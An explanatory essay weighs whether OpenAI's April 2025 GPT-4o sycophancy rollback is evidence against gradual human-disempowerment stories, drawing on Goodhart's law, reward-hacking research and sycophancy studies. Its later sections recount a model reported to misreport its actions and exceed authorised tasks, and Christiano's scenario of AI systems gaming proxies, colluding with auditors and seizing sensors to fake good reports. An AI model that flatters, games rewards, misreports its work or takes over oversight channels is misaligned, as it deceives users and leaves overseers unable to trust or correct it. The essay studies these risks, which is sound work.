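# Does fixing one AI model count as evidence against gradual human disempowerment?

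## What do gradual failure stories claim, and at what level?

Gradual failure stories describe humanity losing control of its future through slow, society-wide change, with no single decisive event. They belong to the debate about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For a long time, the standard scenario in that debate was a sudden one, in which a very capable system with the wrong goals surprises its makers and seizes power. In the gradual stories, companies, governments and private people hand more and more of their work and decisions to AI systems. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but eventually people no longer control the economy, the culture or the state.

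AI companies now sometimes release a new version of a model (a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot), then withdraw it within days and restore the earlier version because users noticed a fault. Engineers call this a rollback. Some readers take a rollback as evidence against gradual failure stories, since people saw the fault and the company fixed it. Whether they are right depends on what the stories claim, and on whether those claims are about single models or about the society that uses them.

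### Getting what one can measure

The most widely read gradual failure story is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His argument starts from a difference between goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that lead to that vote. The results are quick and clear. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice gets no such feedback, because the answer depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Trial and error cannot settle that, so the helper has to understand why a given kind of help would benefit Bob.

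Christiano gives several pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and persuading someone versus helping them find out what is true. The easy goal in each pair is a measurable proxy, a quantity that people pursue in place of what they care about because they can measure it. For example, a police force can count the crimes reported each week but not the burglaries that never happened.

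Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Christiano thinks machine learning will strengthen this tendency because it is a form of trial and error, in which a program tries an enormous number of strategies and keeps those that score well on some numerical objective. AI may well help with goals that are hard to measure, but he thinks it will help more with those that are easy to measure. He therefore expects people who reason and argue about the future they want to lose influence relative to systems that pursue numerical objectives. Over time, he expects those systems to set the direction of society.

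In the failure Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", the proxies eventually stop tracking what they stood for. A police force under pressure to lower complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security does both, but eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. In the persuasion pair, investors try to use their profits to change the world and end up among advisers who are very good at convincing them that they have changed it. Christiano allows that people will catch and patch such failures for a while, but he doubts that there will be any point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and looking prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals being pursued.

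The essay offers no data or dates, and Christiano remarks that none of its concerns are new. He expects these problems *if* researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their user or owner wants. Part II describes a faster failure, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves eventually cause a sudden breakdown. The argument in Part I depends mostly on proxies diverging from the goals they stand for, a problem known as Goodhart's law that has a fair amount of theory behind it.

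### Goodhart's law

This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose two things matter, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the true value of the world is their sum. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Each further unit of either good therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The world starts with 3 of each. Nobody can measure beauty, so a planner maximises happiness alone.

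| Stage | Proxy (*x*) | Omitted good (*y*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Further pressure on the proxy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The starting point uses 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 available, and this slack lets early progress raise both goods. Even a planner who used all the slack on happiness would reach 3.58 and 3, a total of 6.58. Once the slack is gone, every gain in *x* requires a loss in *y*. The proxy rises from the first row to the last, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. Over the same rows, the true value rises, returns to where it began, and then drops well below it.

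Neth does not claim that this always happens. If the same world starts at 2 and 2, with a true value of 4, the single-minded planner still finishes at 4.25, which is an improvement. He takes the underlying model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved in 2020 that maximising such a proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth asks when that leaves people worse off than they were at the start. It does if the present world contains some omitted good whose complete loss would outweigh any gain elsewhere. That seems a modest assumption about a real society. But the result concerns the long run and does not establish how long the good phase lasts.

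AI researchers have found the same rise and fall in experiments. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimised systems against the proxies. As a system moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then stalled or fell while its proxy score kept climbing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation. At first, the answers that score well are mostly good. Hard optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the scores for these depend on superficial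 marks of quality.

A better proxy allows more optimisation before it stops helping, but improving the proxy takes far more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They found that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the distance the system may move from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no gain and risks doing harm. Because of the logarithm, doubling the gain that the data can support requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. On the simple form of the law, a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

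Not every flawed proxy behaves this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the top-scoring answer does no damage however many candidates there are. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects for. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says that strong optimisation stays useful if very large errors are rarer than very large true values, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common.

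So the mechanism is real but conditional. All of the experiments concern one program and one scoring rule, and Christiano's step from there to a whole society is an analogy. The analogy has some support, since profits and complaint counts are proxies too and institutions chased them long before AI. But the experiments contain no voters, courts or journalists who might object when the figures no longer match the facts. Neth's preferred remedy is to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, but in Christiano's story that sense is among the things that fail.

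### Two further versions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus on human participation, whereas Christiano focuses on proxies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. In their account, people gradually lose influence, possibly permanently, as AI takes over the work that gave it to them. They call this process gradual disempowerment. It does not require any AI system to plot, and they say explicitly that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. They also presented the thesis at a major machine learning conference in 2025 as a position paper, which makes an argument rather than reporting experimental findings.

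The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes sudden from gradual paths to existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the risk lies in abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a single superintelligent system whose reach spreads the damage everywhere at once. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions interact and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off the collapse after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption. She writes that no single AI application poses an immediate existential threat on this pathway.

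Unlike Christiano's Part I, Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden catastrophe. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the trigger is only a small part of the cause, and a sturdier society would have survived the same shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, puts her scenario in the same class as that of Kulveit and colleagues. Both depend on an accumulation across society that examining any one AI system would not reveal.

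### Level and visibility

A model-level failure is a fault that is detectable in one AI model's outputs or training and that its developer can repair by changing that model. A system-level failure is a bad outcome that many models, people and institutions produce together, and it may persist after any one of the models is replaced. Some failures of each kind are easy to notice and others are hard.

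| | Obvious | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Model level | Microsoft's Bing Chat turns hostile towards users in early 2023 | A system's score jumps from 23.1% to 80.0% while its work gets no better |
| System level | The financial crisis of 2008 | A crime-prediction program keeps sending police to the same district |

The fault in the Bing case was easy to notice. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative, and users posted the conversations until newspapers picked them up. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a less visible fault. A change to a system's instructions more than tripled its "rationale alignment" score, but the system did this by mimicking vocabulary, and its precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not improve. Anyone could see the problem by comparing the two figures,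 but someone who read only the alignment score would have reported a success.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares system-level failure to the 2008 financial crisis, which it attributes to many individually reasonable choices that together threatened the whole financial system, rather than to any single bank's decision. Such a failure can go unnoticed for years and then become obvious, as the crisis did after a build-up that most people missed.

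The policing example is the most instructive of the four. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes it from a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues. Two districts have equal crime, and a program sends patrols wherever the records show more. By chance the first district starts one report ahead, so the patrol goes there and records the crime it observes, while crime in the second district goes unobserved. The gap in the records grows, and the patrol returns to the first district. Ensign and colleagues showed that such a feedback loop can run away even when police observe crime accurately wherever they are. The database then gives a badly false picture of crime in the city, even though every entry in it is true.

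The boundary between the levels is not sharp. An engineer might break the policing loop by changing how the program weighs its own records, which would make the failure look model-level. But switching to a rival program that learns from the same records in the same way would leave the loop intact. A fault in one model can also become a system-level problem if that model is widely used. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) counts the pervasive adoption of a single model as one form of systemic risk, because one fault then appears everywhere at once. Sydney's behaviour also spread beyond the original model. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the published conversations entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could draw similar behaviour from Llama 3.1, another company's model. They add that the actual harm was small.

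### What counts as an observation

A unit of evidence is what someone observes and counts when testing a claim, such as an output, a conversation, a model, an incident, or a trend in a population. The choice of unit can determine the result. An auditor of the policing program who checked a thousand single records would find no errors, and one who tested the program as a whole might find that it forecast the next month's records very well. To find the fault, an auditor would have to compare patrols with an independent estimate of crime across the whole city over several years.

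Großmann warns against concluding from a harmful outcome that a model is misaligned, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside itself. He also warns against concluding from well-behaved models that society is safe, because he thinks alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole. Others hold that failures of the whole do trace back to misaligned parts, and Christiano's condition about intent alignment shows that one can tell a gradual failure story without accepting Großmann's view.

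There are candidates for a better unit, but none is settled. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, and distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studying the same systems over long periods might reveal a loss of control before the worst of it, but concedes that the decreases may be too subtle to detect in time. Kasirzadeh lists early warning signals among the open questions. This difficulty is also a problem for people who believe gradual failure stories. If nothing need look wrong until late, such a story can become impossible for any observation to contradict, so they should say what would change their minds. Correcting a model tells us about that one model, and it remains unclear which observations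 could bear on a claim about society as a whole.

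## What did the GPT-4o rollback fix, and what did it leave in place?

In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used language models. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

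### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes.

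Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI made its first repair by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. This reduced much of the harm without any retraining. On Monday the company began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

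### How useful changes combined into a fault

To build each update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, which shapes how the model behaves.

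The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

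An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer earns 0.6 + 0.2*w*, so the candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.4. If a change raised *w* from 0 to 0.25, the candid answer would still score higher, at 0.725 to 0.65, and anyone testing that change alone would find that the model still answered candidly. A second change of the same size would raise *w* to 0.5, and the flattering answer would then score higher, at 0.70 to 0.65.

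OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Nobody outside the company has the training data to check this. Still, the account fits the research on Goodhart's law quite well. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a measurable proxy for whether an answer helped, but they are biased towards agreement, and optimisation amplifies that sort of error.

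### Why the tests passed

Before release, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so they had little chance of detecting when the model gave too much encouragement to someone asking for advice about a quarrel.

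OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of everyone else. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the training had gone well, because they would miss some of the same problems as the reward signal.

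Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, came closest to catching the fault. Some reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about a change in tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable test results than to their vague unease, and a week later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened that account to a good engineering report on a service outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

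OpenAI did more than restore the old version. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It later changed its training as well. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, the technical documentation for GPT-5, the next main model in ChatGPT, describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

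### Other models, and the version that came back

The rollback replaced one version of one model. It could not make users enjoy agreement less or make their approval less valuable to companies. It also did not change other companies' models or undo advice that people had already acted on. These conditions matter to accounts of gradual failure, but whether they persisted is an empirical question.

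*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of models from that period. The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and several that anyone can download. They studied what they call social sycophancy, where a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. For instance, when a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the model may reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user's literal words but still tells them what they wanted to hear.

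Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) mainly measured how often answers explicitly endorsed what the user had done, counting only answers that took a clear position. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. In the version published in *Science*, the models did so 48% more on average. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the paper plots each model as a difference from the human rate. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as lying or forging a signature.

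The third set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder describes the case of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

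That last figure sounds worse than it is. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected the posts that way. According to the preprint, they also told the models to answer with only one of two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the writer about half the time. The result shows that the models were poor at telling people they were wrong, but it can't by itself distinguish flattery from bad judgement. The general advice questions are better evidence on that point because the models' answers can be compared with ordinary human replies.

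The GPT-4o in this study dated from November 2024, before the faulty update, and may not be the exact version that OpenAI restored, since the company had updated the model repeatedly. But the study does show that GPT-4o was already siding with people who were in the wrong. The April 2025 update, months later, made this tendency strong enough to cause an outcry. The Decoder adds that even the least sycophantic of the 11 models affirmed users far more than people did. One of the 11 was GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the rollback.

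More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy has lasted, though they differ on how serious it is. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates. Every model gave more considerations in support of the user's view than against it. A few of the earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). One would expect a clearer rise if companies were steadily making their models more flattering to win customers, or a fall instead if the industry had learned from April 2025.

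*The Granularity Gap* (2026) is more reassuring about Google's Gemini models. Their average sycophancy score over 8,830 responses was 1.60 on a scale where higher is worse, which the paper takes to mean that the models are generally safe. More sycophantic answers also tended to score worse for truthfulness (a correlation of 0.40). However, a single AI judge gave both scores at once, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were the best possible, so the paper does not treat the link as an independently verified effect.

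Results also depend on how researchers access a model. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o through the API, the connection for software developers, whereas most people use ChatGPT in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the same 1,000 prompts both ways, and found that the results differed. One of its measures also addresses the coin-toss problem by presenting a dispute from each side in turn and checking whether the model agrees with whoever is speaking. A model that guessed at random would side with both parties only a quarter of the time.

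### People rate agreement highly

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed these ratings on a seven-point scale.

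| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects shrink as the setting becomes more realistic, but they remain clear. Between the first experiment and the last, the effect on participants' belief that they were right falls by half, and the effect on their willingness to repair falls by two thirds. A friendlier tone did not change the effects. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

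Despite this, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say that they would use the same source again for similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A thumbs-up button would record this kind of reaction, so a company that trained a new model on such ratings today would face the same bias that OpenAI faced in 2025.

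The experiments had no neutral condition, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore compare agreement with disapproval, and we would expect people to prefer agreement. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have scored as well as the one that agreed. The researchers left out a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval. They also relied on what participants said they would do and did not observe whether they returned to the chatbot.

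There is even less evidence about people whom the April version had already advised. The closest is a side analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who had participants in the imagined disputes write to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. If ChatGPT had a similar effect in April 2025, some users sent messages they would otherwise have worded differently, and the rollback did not change what they had already sent. But the researchers measured participants' responses straight after a single exchange, so nobody knows whether such effects last for a week or a year.

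*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, reports that chatbots built to be more sycophantic than every commercial model tested did not polarise participants' choices. Both findings can be true, because people can feel more in the right without choosing differently. Together, they support the fairly modest conclusion that sycophantic advice changes how people judge their own conduct in the short run. There is not yet evidence for larger claims about its effects on behaviour.

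### The return of GPT-4o

Users' preferences soon affected what OpenAI sold. In August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing manner, and some users had become attached to it.

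This is limited evidence, because the model that returned in August was not the April update, and warmth is different from flattery. Someone may like a friendly collaborator for writing fiction without wanting to hear that every idea is brilliant. But the two are hard to separate in training. According to the title of a paper that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published in *Nature* in April 2026, training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and make them more sycophantic (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026).

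OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that newer models now offered what people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that percentage counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. Some of the remaining users were so reluctant to lose it that they were making their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a few days before the retirement in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could do this partly because developers still had access to the model through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

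The demand also influenced GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI writes that the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which improved ChatGPT's personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic it is. Individual models now last for months, and GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, but the preference OpenAI was responding to has carried over from one model to the next. This shows that commercial pressure towards a pleasing manner survived the rollback. There was also some pressure in the other direction, since users complained about the April update and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI kept working to reduce sycophancy, and its documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal designed to do so. However, a milder version of the April update might have won the approval without the complaints.

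### A correction before release

In September 2026, OpenAI dealt with a different kind of fault before release, so no rollback was needed. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first.

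This is roughly what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode, when it said it would let bad behaviour block a release. The fault was also easier to test for than sycophancy, because a tester can compare the model's report of its actions with a log of them, and compare both with what the user permitted. A tester has no such record to check when judging whether someone deserved encouragement in a quarrel with their sister.

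By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less likely to stop halfway, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep a model within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles. Customers want models that finish the job, just as they want models that are pleasant to talk to, and cancelling one release does not change that.

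Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would keep the same underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the problem, and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon followed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it on 17 November for complex professional work, a few days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market.

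## Does a quick correction count against a gradual failure story?

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update of GPT-4o within days, and someone who doubts gradual failure stories can fairly cite this. The fault was the kind Christiano describes, because training on users' thumbs-up ratings had helped produce a model that pleased people at the expense of helping them.

### The case for counting it

In Christiano's story, the figures keep improving while people lose the ability to see what has gone wrong. OpenAI's test results also looked good in April 2025, but people still noticed the problem. CNN (2025) reported that users were sharing screenshots of ChatGPT's absurd praise. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, includes an anecdote from Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. He said that while the update was live, he received at least ten times as many "universal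 theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email each day as usual.

The fault also hurt the company. The newsletter Interconnects called the update OpenAI's least transparent release in a while and wrote that it had sparked an immediate crisis. A business whose customers can post screenshots and switch to a rival has a reason to fix such faults, whatever its managers think about the long term. The fix was also easy, because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it in about a day.

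Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the general argument behind this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by building successive versions, testing them in the real world and fixing problems as they appeared. Barnett and colleagues think the same process made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI deployed models, observed problems and patched them without discovering a key solution to alignment.

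Barnett and colleagues expect course correction to keep working because they don't expect AI to jump from harmless to all-powerful. They think AI systems will spend a good while in a middle range, where people can still observe problems and correct them. Microsoft is an example of something in that range, since it would be hard to shut down but cannot easily take over the world.

The argument from quick corrections was aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts a sudden catastrophe. If anything, it works better against gradual stories. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence, so practice on weaker systems may not help. Someone who expects the damage to take decades can't give that reply, because decades allow many tries.

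A quick correction is some evidence against a gradual failure story. Its strength depends on what we should have expected to see if the story were true.

### "For a while"

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that "for a while" people will overcome proxy failures by recognising them, improving the proxies and imposing ad hoc restrictions on manipulation and abuse. OpenAI's response to sycophancy in 2025 fits that description closely. Staff recognised the problem, changed how they used feedback, and promised to let bad behaviour block a release.

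Christiano expects repairs to become harder. As the whole system grows more complex, people can no longer work out what went wrong by reasoning, so they rely on trial and error for repairs too. But trial and error needs a score, and any score for repair work is another proxy, perhaps one measured over a longer period. Eventually, large-scale attempts at repair meet resistance from millions of systems that are each pursuing something simple.

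OpenAI's repair in April 2025 was a small step of this kind. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its fuller account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy because someone who enjoys flattery may later regret acting on it. However, a person can stay satisfied for years with advice that has made them worse off, and errors in a slower measure take longer to find.

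*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that repairs tend not to last, because adding a new training signal can upset an existing balance and undo earlier fixes. It also argues that as models become more capable and developers train them on more tasks, it becomes more likely that some task will reward cheating without anyone noticing. This is a reason to expect repair to get harder, as Christiano's argument requires, but no measurements support it.

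Part II of Christiano's essay discusses AI systems that seek influence for themselves. He thinks society may not respond to the danger until it gets a clear warning shot, a failure serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they can't recover. If people do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", he writes, there may be no medium-sized warning shots.

He worries about what everyone else learns when companies fix small faults, though he isn't recommending that companies leave those faults alone. The public sees a series of minor embarrassments, each one fixed, and so has little reason to support expensive protections against a larger failure. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Aviation is evidence against it, because airlines and investigators learned a great deal from incidents in which nobody died. The remark also fits a sudden failure better than a slow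 one, since a slow decline may contain no warning shots of any size.

### A story made of successful fixes

In 2021, Christiano published a more detailed story in which people spend most of their time fixing things and usually succeed. AI systems run factories, investment funds and much of the armed forces. People can no longer follow the reasoning behind the systems' decisions, so they judge those decisions by their results.

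Some embarrassing failures happen early on. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without the revenue to support it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the city's communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

None of these problems is hard to fix. Owners penalise advisers when fraud comes to light later, so the advisers learn to avoid anything people will eventually recognise as fraud. When someone corrects an audit, the factory's score uses the corrected figures. Commanders check the city by satellite instead of relying on its own reports. People audit the auditors and install a hundred cameras to back up the one that might fail. Each repair ties the systems' scores to a judgement that is made later or is harder to fool.

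Meanwhile, people get beautiful new homes and excellent products, and are healthier and happier by every measure they have. In the discussion below the story, Christiano explained that the early scandals are warning shots, which people use to justify deploying systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods.

The repairs only delay when people judge the outcome or add more sensors, so the systems still aim for an outcome that looks good to people in hindsight. By the end, people have built an enormous apparatus to make sure that nobody ever reports trouble. The machines can achieve that by preventing trouble or by controlling the reports, and eventually they become able to control the reports. They seize the sensors and data centres, and humans are dead or powerless while every record shows that all is well. Christiano added in the discussion that trying to suppress near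 misses may turn them into full-blown catastrophes.

If the world were going this way, we would see a long run of successful corrections first, so a single one should not be much comfort. But Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse, and he put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He also imagined the change taking about three years from when the world becomes "kind of weird", and thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. This makes it harder to use his story as one of slow decline, and brings him closer to Barnett and colleagues than one might expect.

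### The faults that nobody corrects

There is a more ordinary reason to be careful with corrections, whether or not Christiano is right about the future. Companies correct the faults that somebody has noticed, and this selection effect makes the corrected faults unrepresentative of faults in general.

Suppose people notice 20 faults in AI models and companies quickly fix 19 of them. Anyone reading about these cases would see a success rate of 95%. The true rate would also depend on how many faults went unnoticed, which the list of corrections wouldn't show. If another 5 went unnoticed, the true rate would be 19 out of 25, or 76%. If another 180 did, it would be 19 out of 200, or less than 10%.

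The sycophancy episode shows how a fault can go uncorrected while it is mild. Goedecke wrote at the time, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, that people had for months been making fun of OpenAI's models for excessive flattery. He had already advised users to pretend that their work was someone else's to avoid excessive praise. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* draws on a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this had been happening for some time before the update made it much worse. OpenAI withdrew the extreme version. Counting this as one fault and one fix misses the months in which a milder form of the same fault was in use.

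Internal testing has a related problem, because someone has to think of a fault before writing a test for it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* complains that OpenAI tests for particular things and not for worrying behaviour in general. The company promised a sycophancy test after April 2025, but this does not help with the next fault that nobody has named. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) is more forgiving, because the effects of a change in tone or personality are harder to predict than what could go wrong if a model supplies a specific piece of harmful information. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything and expects to learn about subtler changes from real-world use, which again depends on what users happen to notice.

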